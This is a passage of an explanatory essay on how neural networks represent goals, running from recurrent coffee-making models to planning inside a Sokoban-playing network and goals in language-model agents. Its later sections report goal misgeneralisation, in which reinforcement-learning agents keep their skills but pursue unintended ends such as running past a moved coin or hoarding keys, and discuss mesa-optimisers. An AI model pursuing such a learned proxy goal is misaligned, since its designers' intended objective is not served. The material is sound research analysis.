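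To test the network, Botvinick and Plaut let it act without correction. A small simulation of the kitchen carried out the network's most active output and produced the next input.

| Instruction | Coffee | Tea | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tea | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| None | 55 | 45 | 0 |

Every run reproduced one of the six training sequences exactly, and all six occurred. This is good evidence that a system without goal nodes can carry out a hierarchical routine, but weak evidence of flexibility, because the test covered only sequences the network had practised.

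### How the hidden pattern keeps track of the task

Botvinick and Plaut plotted the network's hidden patterns in two dimensions, placing similar patterns close together. When the network added sugar, its patterns followed close but separate paths for coffee making and tea making, so it used similar patterns for the same action while keeping information about the wider task. The patterns for adding cream also differed depending on whether it had already added sugar.

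A single hidden unit can show how recurrent connections preserve such a fact. Suppose its bias is −3, its connection to itself has a weight of 6, and pouring sugar adds 6 to its input for one step. Its activation *m* then changes according to

*m*(*t*) = *f*(6*m*(*t* − 1) − 3 + 6*s*(*t*)),

where *s*(*t*) is 1 if sugar has just gone in and 0 otherwise. Without sugar, the unit settles at about 0.07. Pouring sugar raises it to 0.97, and it then settles at about 0.93 and stays there. It now carries the information that the drink has sugar, although nothing in the current view shows this. The trained network spreads such information over many units, and the same units also help to represent the task and the current step.

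The waiter's problem has a similar solution. Botvinick and Plaut trained the network again, with separate instruction units for zero, one and two spoonfuls, and it performed all three versions without error. Its hidden patterns were very similar at steps the versions shared, but they differed enough for it to fetch a second spoonful only when the order required one. No programmer had to decide whether these were one schema or three. But each amount had its own instruction unit and training sequence, so the simulation does not show that the network could add three spoonfuls.

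### What happens when noise disturbs the pattern

Botvinick and Plaut simulated distraction by adding random numbers to the hidden activations after every step. In the single-unit example, if a disturbance lowers *m* from 0.93 to 0.63, the unit climbs through 0.69, 0.75 and 0.82 and returns to 0.93. If the disturbance lowers *m* to 0.43, the unit falls through 0.40, 0.35 and 0.29 and settles at 0.07. This erases the record of the sugar, but the error may not appear until the network has to choose between adding sugar and moving on.

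The full network behaved similarly. Under light noise, it made most of its errors at the transitions between subtasks, usually inserting or omitting a whole subtask. It might add sugar a second time, leave out the cream or put cream in the tea. Before it added sugar again, its hidden pattern had typically drifted over several steps toward the one it used before adding any. People make comparable slips. William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and got into bed.

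The network also produced a new prediction. Noise in the middle of adding cream caused many mistakes at the next transition, while the same amount of noise at the end of the subtask caused none. The network's patterns for "sugar already added" and "sugar not yet added" are closest together in the middle, where the difference does not affect the next action. In an experiment by Botvinick and Lauren Bylsma, people who made coffee repeatedly also made more errors after interruptions in the middle of a subtask.

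The network was more likely to slip from making tea into making coffee when it had practiced coffee more. Botvinick and Plaut retrained it with different proportions of the two tasks, then had it make tea under noise. The odds of its adding cream were 0.02 when training had contained five times as much tea as coffee, 0.07 when the amounts were equal, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common.

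Stronger noise produced behaviour resembling action disorganisation syndrome, a condition in which brain damage disrupts everyday sequences of actions. Actions outside any completed subtask rose from 1% of all actions at a noise variance of 0.10 to 58% at 0.50. Omissions also became a larger share of errors as total errors increased, as they do across patients, a pattern the 2000 model did not reproduce. But the network's match to patients is rough. At a variance of 0.20, omissions made up 77% of its errors, compared with about 30–40% in studies of patients.

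### Is the context pattern a goal?

The most direct test of an explicit goal is to change it and see whether behaviour changes. One of Botvinick and Plaut's analyses comes close to this. They took the network's hidden pattern at the end of adding sugar to tea and gradually moved it toward the corresponding coffee pattern, while keeping the view of the cup and spoon the same. Activation of "put down" fell and activation of "look at the carton" rose, until the network favoured fetching the cream. The hidden pattern therefore helps to cause the choice, as well as allowing an observer to identify the task.

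This falls short of an explicit goal. The manipulation changed the pattern at only one step, and the network may represent the difference between tea and coffee in another form at other steps. The pattern also combines information about the task, the current step and past actions. It shows which sequence is in progress, but nothing in the analysis suggests that it specifies an outcome such as "the drink is sweet". An engineer who wanted the network to make sweet tea without stirring, or to add cream to tea on one occasion, would have no obvious item to replace.

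### Cooper and Shallice's tests of the network

For their 2006 critique, *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior*, Cooper and Shallice built their own version of the recurrent network and tested it beyond the original simulations. They reported four difficulties:

- Under noise, the network often left out the sugar.
- A method of adding sugar that it had learned in coffee making did not transfer to tea making.
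- It failed when the lid of the sugar bowl began in a state that training had not included.
- When it learned one task after another, it lost the earlier one.

The omissions mainly affect how well the network models human slips, which are fairly rare. The other three results concern flexibility, and some support explicit goals better than others.

Transfer is the most relevant difference between the models. In a model with a goal of sweetening the drink, any method attached to that goal is available in every task that includes it. The recurrent network has no shared goal to which methods can be attached. It learned to continue from particular hidden patterns, which differ between coffee and tea. But a programmer supplied the goal and attached the methods in the 2000 model, so it shows how a goal makes transfer easy once the right connections exist but doesn't show how people acquire them.

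The lid causes a problem because the network relies on context. In the coffee sequences, the bowl is closed when the network first looks at it, so the network puts down the spoon, removes the lid, picks the spoon up again and scoops. If the bowl is already open, the network receives the same input, an open bowl and a held spoon, that it has learned to respond to by scooping. Its hidden pattern is different, though, because it has not just removed a lid. Memory for context helps the network choose among actions when situations look identical, but it can interfere when a step is unnecessary.

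Passing this test does not require a stored goal. The compiled circuits described earlier choose each action from the present situation, so a circuit with a rule for an open bowl would scoop at once. PLANEX would skip the unnecessary step by finding the latest part of its plan whose conditions held. The failure is therefore evidence against this network's way of using its history, and only indirect evidence for goal nodes.

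Networks that store many skills in the same weights can lose an earlier task when they learn a new one, even if they have goal units. Botvinick and Plaut had already acknowledged this problem in 2004, and they mixed coffee and tea tasks throughout training to avoid it. They appealed to a theory in which one part of the brain learns quickly and replays its memories, so that a slower system can learn new skills alongside old ones. Their simulation did not include the fast system.

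### Crux actions, interchangeable means and learning

Cooper and Shallice also argued that the structure of routine behaviour makes sense only in relation to goals. One argument starts from what psychologists call crux actions. When someone adds sugar from a packet, pouring the sugar is the crux, while picking up the packet and tearing it open are preparation. A person can skip the tearing if the packet is already open, but not the pouring. This difference depends on what the subtask is supposed to achieve, not on the movements themselves.

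The recurrent network's training procedure treated failing to pour and failing to put down an empty packet as the same kind of error. Rewarding the network for sweet coffee would give more weight to mistakes with the sugar, and the trained network still would not need to store a goal.

The argument from interchangeable means is harder to answer in this way. Adding sugar from a packet and adding it from a bowl achieve the same goal with different movements. In Botvinick and Plaut's task, the movements for adding sugar from a packet are much more like those for adding coffee, which also comes in a packet. In both cases the network picks up a packet, opens it, pours it into the cup, puts it down, picks up the spoon and stirs. A system that groups sequences by their movements would therefore group the two packet sequences together. It would have to take the result into account to group the sugar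 packet sequence with the sugar bowl sequence.

Goals also help people apply what they learn in one task to another. Someone who discovers that honey sweetens coffee can try it in tea, because the new method is attached to the goal of sweetness and not just to the coffee routine.

Cooper and Shallice then argued that the recurrent network relies on goals that its description leaves out. They held that the instruction units supply an intention. Botvinick and Plaut had treated these units as another kind of perception, comparable to the cue cards that experimenters show to patients, and the network completed valid sequences without them. But in those runs a random initial pattern determined whether the network made coffee or tea. The network needs an instruction to make the drink that someone has asked for, and in the waiter simulation only the instruction distinguished the orders at the start.

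The instruction resembles a procedural goal in a belief-desire-intention agent, which is a call to run a suitable plan. It selects a sequence of actions, but the network never compares it with the state of the cup. The instruction is also present for only one step, so changing a drink order partway through would mean altering the pattern of hidden-unit activity or presenting a new instruction at a point where none appeared in training.

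Cooper and Shallice's other example is the action "fixate sugar", which directs the network's gaze to the sugar. In the training sequences, this action sometimes brings a packet into view and sometimes a closed bowl. A separate action, "fixate sugar bowl", directs the gaze specifically to the bowl. Cooper and Shallice claimed that "fixate sugar" therefore works as a goal. It marks the start of sweetening the drink without specifying how, and the object that comes into view determines the method.

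This claim is only partly convincing. Like a goal, the output leaves the means open, but it lasts for only one step, nothing checks whether the network has achieved it, and looking at sugar is different from having sugar in the cup. The example is stronger as a criticism of how the researchers set up the task. They gave both sources of sugar the same gaze action, so the network did not have to discover that a packet and a bowl serve the same purpose.

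### The reply and the rejoinder

In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that their critics had mistaken several superficial features of one implementation for fundamental parts of the theory, underestimated the computational power of recurrent networks in general, and in some ways mischaracterised how the two accounts are related.

Botvinick and Plaut's distinction between a theory and its implementation is reasonable. In their 2004 theory, knowledge of a routine lies in distributed, learned patterns, with no separate structure for each schema. The theory does not depend on having exactly 50 hidden units, on the particular training set, or on giving each action its own unit, which they had described as a convenience. Later work on systematicity gives them some support. Lake and Baroni's networks recombined familiar instructions well after one kind of training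 and badly after another, though their architecture differed from Botvinick and Plaut's.

Recurrent networks can in principle carry out a very wide range of computations, but this does little to settle whether goals are necessary, because one of those computations could be the goal hierarchy of the 2000 model. If a network passed the transfer test by learning a reusable pattern for "sweeten the drink", the result would support both learned, distributed representations and explicit goals. A network would have to pass without such a pattern to show that goals are unnecessary.

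In their final rejoinder, *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) rejected the claim that their criticisms concerned only the implementation. They raised concerns about several adjustments that Botvinick and Plaut had made to the network in reply, and objected that the reply did not address how these changes might interact. The objection is fair, because a change that helps a network recover from an unexpected event may also alter its pattern of slips, which was the main evidence for the original model. A convincing repair has to achieve the new successes and preserve the old ones in the same network.

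Cooper and Shallice also returned to the role of the training set. The network's errors depend on which sequences the researchers chose and how often they presented them, as the cream-in-tea results show. This dependence can be a strength, since human slips also depend on habit. But it gives the modeller a lot of freedom, and a realistic training set would have to come from a record of what people do in kitchens.

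The two sides also disagree about where routine action ends. Many psychologists distinguish a system for familiar sequences from one that handles new or difficult situations, and the rejoinder discusses how each model relates the two. If coping with an open sugar bowl belongs to the second system, the recurrent network can remain a good theory of habits. Its behaviour would then resemble that of overtrained rats that keep pressing a lever for a devalued food, and would offer little evidence that flexible behaviour is possible without goals. The network's failure is more serious if people cope with the open bowl as part of the routine. This reading seems more plausible, because an open bowl seems too ordinary to require deliberate problem solving.

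### Adding goal units to a recurrent network

*The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2014) combines the two approaches in a learning network that has units for goals. The paper starts from the observation that a routine consists of coherent subsequences, such as sweetening the tea, which can occur in different tasks. Transitions between subsequences are less coherent and more prone to error than the steps within them.

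At each step, the network receives its current goals and perceptual input, and produces the next action and the next goals. Those goals become input on the following step, forming the circuit in the paper's title. In a practised routine, the network can update its goals by itself. A separate system for non-routine behaviour can also set them, which allows deliberate control of the routine.

A small calculation shows what such a unit can add at the point where tea and coffee making diverge. Suppose that, after adding sugar, the network puts down the spoon if

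5*c* + 3*g*

is positive and looks for the cream if it is negative. Here *c* is what the hidden pattern contributes (positive for tea, negative for coffee) and *g* is the goal unit, which is 1 for tea, −1 for coffee and 0 if the network has none.

| Situation | *c* | *g* | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, no goal unit | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | Put down the spoon |
| Tea, noise, no goal unit | −0.3 | 0 | −1.5 | Look for the cream |
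| Tea, noise, goal unit on | −0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | Put down the spoon |
| Guest switches to a drink with cream | 0.2 | −1 | −2.0 | Look for the cream |

In the third row, the goal prevents an error that noise would have caused. In the fourth, changing one unit redirects the routine halfway through, with no new training. A user can read and replace the goal separately from the network's skills, so it is explicit in the sense used here. The network needs no stack because it can hold a goal for the whole task alongside one for the current subtask.

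The practised network may depend very little on its goal units as long as nothing unusual happens. Its weights can link each situation and context directly to the next action, and the goal matters when noise, an interruption or a new request favours a different action. Soar's chunking has a similar effect, since a learned rule removes the need for a subgoal while the task goal stays in memory. A network with goal units can therefore account for the evidence that routine sequences run without constant attention to goals, and still allow someone to intervene.

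Goal units do not by themselves solve the transfer problem. The network still has to learn that the packet and the bowl both serve the goal of sweetening, and that this goal is the same in tea and coffee. If a researcher labels the subtasks during training, the labels supply part of that knowledge. But Botvinick and Plaut's objection about subtask boundaries then applies again, because someone has to decide where each goal begins and ends.

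### Sustained goals in models of the prefrontal cortex

Research on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's frontal lobes, suggests a form that goal units could take in people. In 2001, Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed an influential theory that this region maintains patterns of activity representing goals and the means to achieve them. Signals from these patterns favour the pathways elsewhere in the brain that suit the current task, so the goal does not have to contain the details of each response.

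In the Stroop task, a standard example, people see a colour word in coloured ink, such as "green" in red, and have to name the ink colour. Most adults have had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours, so they tend to read the word unless something supports the weaker response. In a 1990 model by Cohen and colleagues, task units provide this support.

A simplified version shows how. Each pathway, one for words and one for ink, has a hidden unit for red and one for green. Every hidden unit has a bias of −4. A stimulus adds 2.5 to the unit it matches and subtracts 2.5 from the other, and an active task pattern adds 4 to both units in its pathway. The logistic function then gives the following activations:

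- Without the task pattern, the units receive −1.5 and −6.5 and reach 0.18 and 0.00, a difference of 0.18.
- With it, they receive 2.5 and −2.5 and reach 0.92 and 0.08, a difference of about 0.85.

Suppose practice has given the word pathway an output weight of 3 and the ink pathway a weight of 1.5. Multiplying each difference by its weight gives the support for each response to the word "green" in red ink.

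| Sustained pattern | Support for "green" from the word | Support for "red" from the ink | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.27 | "Green" |
| Name the ink | 0.54 | 1.27 | "Red" |
| Read the word | 2.54 | 0.27 | "Green" |

The weights are the same in all three rows. Replacing the sustained pattern changes the response immediately, so the model passes the changed-goal test for the tasks it has learned. If the pattern fades while the person should be naming the ink color, the stronger habit determines the response. The pattern can be distributed over many units because only its effect on the two pathways matters.

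Botvinick and Plaut see their network as closely related to such models because its context pattern also selects among the actions that a situation prompts. But the coffee network's hidden layer changes with every step, while a prefrontal pattern is supposed to stay steady through many steps. A steady pattern is easier to replace as a unit, and it doesn't have to be preserved through changes at each new action.

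A system that holds a pattern steadily also needs a way to drop it. In 2005, Nicolas Rougier and colleagues added a gate to control the prefrontal layer. While the gate is closed, the current pattern persists despite new input. When expected rewards fail to arrive, the gate lets the layer drop that pattern and try another. They trained the network on several tasks using objects that varied in colour, shape, size and other features. In one task, the network had to name a feature of an object, and only one dimension was relevant for a run of trials. The prefrontal layer developed patterns that represented a whole dimension, such as colour, rather than particular colours.

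A pattern that favours everything in the colour pathway helps the network deal with new objects, because it works for any colour that pathway can process, including one the network has never had to name in that task. A pattern tied to "red" and "blue" would not help with green. The blog essay *generalization and symbolic processing* (2006) reports that such a network responded correctly to objects whose combinations of features had not appeared in training.

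The essay also describes tests with parts of the network removed or replaced. Versions without the adaptive gate performed worse than the full network, as did a version whose prefrontal layer worked like a simple recurrent network, the kind Botvinick and Plaut used for coffee making. In these tasks, recurrent memory alone was not enough, and the network benefited from being able to hold a pattern and replace it at the right time. The tests covered only a few networks and training methods, so they do not rule out a recurrent network that learns to hold and replace patterns in this way.

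The network learned its prefrontal patterns, which partly answers the complaint that modellers have to build goals in. The researchers still designed the gate and chose tasks that rewarded attending to a single dimension. The network also learned to hold something simpler than a goal such as "the drink is sweet". "Respond to colour" selects a way of responding and can apply to any number of objects, but it doesn't describe a state of the world that the network could compare with its input to determine when to stop.

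## Planning inside networks trained by reinforcement

Researchers who modelled coffee-making either built goals into a network or showed it the correct action at every step. Reinforcement learning usually involves neither. A network plays a game, a separate program awards points for what happens, and a training procedure makes the actions that led to more points more likely. Researchers have looked for plans and goals inside some of these networks and edited what they found.

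### How reward shapes a policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed. Take a network that moves right with probability *p* = *f*(*w*), where *f* is the logistic function and the weight *w* starts at 0, so *p* is 0.5. The network moves right and collects a total reward *G* of 11. A second output, called the critic, had predicted a total *V* of 8. A common training rule then changes the weight by

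Δ*w* = *η*(*G* − *V*)(1 − *p*),

where *η* sets the size of each adjustment. With *η* = 0.1 the change is 0.15, and *p* rises to 0.54. If the move had brought only 5 points, *p* would have fallen to 0.46.

The reward enters this calculation only through *G*, which the training program computes. After training, an engineer can delete the scoring program and the network will act as before. The critic still forecasts reward, but the action outputs do not depend on its forecast. Reward can therefore shape every weight without the network containing a description of what was rewarded.

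### A puzzle and a network without a planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes in an area of 8 × 8 squares. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, list the usual rewards: 1 point for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, 10 for finishing the level, and −0.1 for every move. A player who finishes in 30 moves without taking any box off a target earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points.

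In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the puzzle game Sokoban. They gave it no model of the game in which to try out moves and no search routine. It still rivalled systems that had both, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. They argued that it had learned to plan, but complex learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

The network has three layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before each move. Each channel is a grid with one activation per square of the board. A square's new activations depend mainly on those of the squares around it, and the same weights apply at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy, with about 1.3 million weights, for two billion moves. It solved 99.3% of new levels from the ordinary set and 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set.

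### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another network of this type and looked for two facts about each square: from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The answer to each can be up, down, left, right or never. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict such facts from a network's activations. A probe takes the 32 activations *g* that one layer holds for a square, and gives each answer *k* the score

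*l*ₖ = **w**ₖ · *g*,

where **w**ₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction.

With five possible answers, the probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. When Bush and colleagues gave similar probes the board instead of the activations, the probes did far worse. Across the whole board, the predictions from the activations formed connected routes, usually from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues, studying their own network, could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

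In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan in that network without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which hold the planned moves of the boxes and the agent. In a "push right" channel, for instance, a high activation at a square means a box there will go right.

To test this classification, they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute short-term information. The success rate fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41%, so the larger effect does not come merely from erasing more channels.

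### How a route grows

Taufeeque and colleagues then traced how the weights build a route. One set of weights starts short pieces of route beside the boxes and targets, and another extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 6. A simplified "push right" channel would develop like this:

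| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two ends of the route meet after three updates, whereas extending it only from the box would take five. These weights activate the square that a push leads to, so they contain part of a model of the game. This network uses that model to plan, whereas the theorem about world models described earlier could not show whether an agent does so.

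If a square has two possible directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other and the stronger one wins. Separate long-term channels are not subject to this competition, so the network can store a plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down from the same square later. After the first push, the network transfers the second move to a short-term channel.

The network can also abandon a route. Walls produce negative activations, which the extension weights carry back along the path. In one level, the route growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight ahead, because the weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning. It ran into a wall, turned, and ran into another. The negative activation then weakened the route back to the junction, and a different branch took over and met the route coming from the box. When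 the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

### What happens when researchers edit the plan

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so all three groups also changed the activations. Bush and colleagues built 400 levels that had a short route and a long one, half for edits to the agent's route and half for edits to a box's route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for a suitable direction at the start of the long one:

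*g*′ = *g* + **w**ₖ.

They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The other two studies measured whether an edit changed the next move.

| Study | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | The agent's route | 90–99%, depending on the layer (28–34% with random weights) |
| Bush and colleagues | A box's route | 56–81% (4–32% with random weights) |
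| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | A box's direction, through a probe | 49% on average; 82.5% if any alternative direction counts |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | A box's direction, through the path channels | 86% if any alternative direction counts |

The 49% figure comes from hard levels and is partly due to edits that would have trapped a box. The network tended not to follow these edits, so the 2024 study also counted success in any of the three alternative directions. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed and followed a better plan, which shows that it can replace a lost plan with another that leads to the same targets.

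### Extra thinking time

A thinking step is a turn on which the network receives the same board again and its chosen action has no effect. In the 2024 study, six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. Of these levels, 6.9% changed from failed to solved and 2.2% from solved to failed. With more than 16 steps, the success rate dropped slightly.

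On the levels that became solvable, the network had been putting its first box on a target about four steps too early. The extra time let it extend its plan before making a move it could not undo. Bush and colleagues also compared versions of their network saved at different points in training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once their probes could decode its plans well.

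When nothing forces the network to wait, it often walks in a circle before touching a box. A four-step circle lowers the score by 0.4 points, while failing to finish a level forfeits the 10-point bonus. In the 2024 study, six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original course for at least the next 30 moves in at least 60% of the levels.

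The network's circling appears to serve a tacit goal of gaining time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect whether the network was circling, and it did little better than always predicting that it was. But a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in another form.

### The plan, the targets and the objective

The Sokoban network's plan is explicit in much the same way as a STRIPS plan, since researchers can read it and change it without changing the weights. However, the plan specifies which moves to make, not the goal they serve.

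The target squares come closer to an explicit goal. They are visible in the input, and several channels store their positions. If a level designer moves a target, the network plans a route to the new square without any change to its weights. Chapman's Blockhead similarly read its goal from a model stack on the table. The edits described above changed routes and moves, so they do not show what would happen if a target's stored position changed but the board did not. Every layer receives the board again on each pass, so the network would probably restore the original position.

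The objective of having boxes on targets seems to be a compiled goal. None of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled in 2025 represents it, though 21 channels remain unexplained. The weights that start routes at the targets make the network behave as if it had this objective. To make the network clear boxes off the targets instead, an engineer would probably have to change those weights.

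The network does not seem to store the penalty for each move either. In one experiment, researchers gave it two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. It chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but the shorter one when the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter still needed two. The network usually picks short routes because they connect sooner, so its behaviour fit the reward in training.

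### Agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong end

In Sokoban, pushing boxes onto targets earns reward in both training and testing, so success does not show exactly what the network has learned to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created environments in which the possible goals lead to different behavior. In the video game CoinRun, an agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

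Two other experiments produced different kinds of mistake:

- Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem 89% of the time, following the colour and not the shape.
- Agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

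Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every one made sense. A reward for keys would have encouraged much the same behaviour in training as a reward for chests, but the agents' later behaviour better fits a reward for keys.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour *τ* must satisfy

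*p*ₐ(*τ*) > *p*_d(*τ*).

Here *p*ₐ is the probability of the behaviour if the agent is pursuing a reward function, averaged over the candidate reward functions, and *p*_d is the probability of the behaviour if the agent is following an arbitrary policy. The definition distinguishes an agent that skilfully goes to the wrong place from one that gets stuck.

Several goals can explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been seeking the wall at the end of the level, though further tests favoured a tendency to move right. Even a correct description of that tendency does not show whether the network stores a goal, because an agent whose only goal is tacit could satisfy the definition.

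Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to seek the coin through further training on the changed levels, without any reward information there. These remedies change what the agent learns, so they don't amount to changing a goal at run time.

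### A maze network that researchers can redirect

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. Mini and colleagues placed it elsewhere and studied mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes, and in others it headed for the corner.

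The mouse's choice depended partly on distance. Using three measures of distance, the researchers could predict with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the length of the route. This suggests that cheese close by on the screen attracts the mouse even when walls make the route long.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 activations at that stage, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target.

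To measure their control, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps leading straight to the chosen square:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the probability per step averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. If every step had the average probability, the chance of following a ten-step route without a detour would be about 1.3% with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also use information about the cheese that these edits did not change.

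Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. Researchers can use the channels to change the mouse's destination without retraining, which the researchers who edited Sokoban routes did not attempt. But an activation that marks a square could mean "go here" or "the cheese is here". The second seems more likely, because the channels follow the visible cheese. Mini and colleagues also report that subtracting the cheese's contribution often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

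On that reading, the edit gives the network a false belief about where the cheese is, and the tendency to approach cheese remains in the later weights. The stored position works as a destination only because those weights direct the agent toward it. The tendency to approach the corner is separate. The researchers could strengthen it by adding a pattern of activations, but subtracting the same pattern did not weaken it.

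### The networks on the five tests

| Test | Sokoban network | Maze network | Agents of Langosco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed starting state | Pass on most new levels of ordinary difficulty | Handles new mazes, but does not always seek cheese outside the usual region | Keep their skill, but the CoinRun agent misses a coin that has moved |
| Substituted means | Pass in examples where walls appeared or vanished during play | Not tested, because each square has only one direct route | Not tested separately |
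| New combination of known subtasks | Partial | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stopping when the goal is already met | Not tested, because the game ends | Not tested, because the game ends | Fail for keys, which they collect beyond what they need |
| Changed goal without retraining | Pass for new target squares, but not for a new objective | Partial, when researchers edit activations | Fail, because nothing in the input can specify a new goal |

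The Sokoban network partly handled new combinations when tested on larger levels with more boxes. Its final stage accepts only boards of the original size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small readout that predicts the next move from the recurrent layers. The altered network solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than 10 squares long in both directions. It also solved zigzag levels on boards up to 15 × 15. In 2025, multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 extended this limit to 25 × 25, because activation faded more slowly along long routes.

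The network also has a rare failure that resembles the Sussman anomaly. In one level, it puts a box on a target, removes the box to make room for a second one, and then repeats the exchange indefinitely. The network has no goal stack, so a stack cannot be the only cause of such failures.

### A searcher or a set of heuristics?

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the Sokoban network is one. They found the main parts of a search algorithm in it: a representation of states, a model of what actions do, a way of choosing which routes to extend, and a measure of value. They identify the measure of value with the strength of activation in the path channels. Targets raise this activation, obstacles lower it, and the network uses it to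 choose between routes.

The 2024 study, from the same research organisation, had favoured the opposite conclusion, though with low confidence. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. The researchers found no separate value for each plan in the activations. The number of thinking steps a level needed also did not correspond to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

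The later analysis partly answers this objection by showing that the network holds competing routes at the same time and by identifying the weights that determine which one is used. The evidence that the network searches for a route to a target is much stronger than the evidence that a stored version of the reward guides the search, because the network's measure of value does not track the penalty that the reward placed on moves.

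A defender of the heuristic reading can also point to behaviour that the analysis does not explain. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes leads the network to a different, worse plan. Researchers cannot yet explain what determines when it switches from one box to another. But ordinary search programs use imperfect heuristics too, and four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar path channels and ways of extending routes.

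The result may depend on the network's design, since its channels match the squares of the board and its recurrent layers can improve a plan over time. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without recurrent memory on Sokoban. A probe could read future box moves from this network's activations too, but the network made its plan from scratch before each move, so waiting could not improve the plan.

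## Goals in language models, in text and in activations

A language model usually gets its goal in plain words, whereas researchers had to search the activations of the Sokoban and maze networks for anything resembling a goal. A language model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly adds the predicted token to the text and runs the network again with the same weights.

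An agent built on such a model also has tools, like a web browser. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, the tool runs, its result is added to the text, and the model continues from there. The text the model can read at one time, called its context, serves as the agent's working state and includes any constraints and unfinished subgoals.

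When a user tells a coding agent to repair a website's login page without changing the database, the instruction is an explicit goal. If the user replaces "login page" with "search page", the agent does different work even though its weights are the same. The agent might write a task list: reproduce the error, find the cause, correct it, and run the tests. These items are explicit subgoals, which the model itself can add and edit.

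The network uses the instruction through attention, an operation that passes information between positions in the text. The current position has a pattern *q*, and each position *i* that it can draw on has a pattern *k*ᵢ to match against *q* and a pattern *v*ᵢ to pass on. The operation computes the sum of *α*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where

*α*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ).

(Real networks also scale the products.) If the instruction has a match score of 4 and each record of a past action has a score of 1, the instruction gets 67% of the weight when there are 10 records and 17% when there are 100. A transformer contains many such operations, and training can make the instruction stand out much more, so we can't predict how a real agent behaves from these figures. But they show that the influence of a goal in the text can vary, whereas the goal formula in STRIPS has the same effect no matter how much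 else is in memory.

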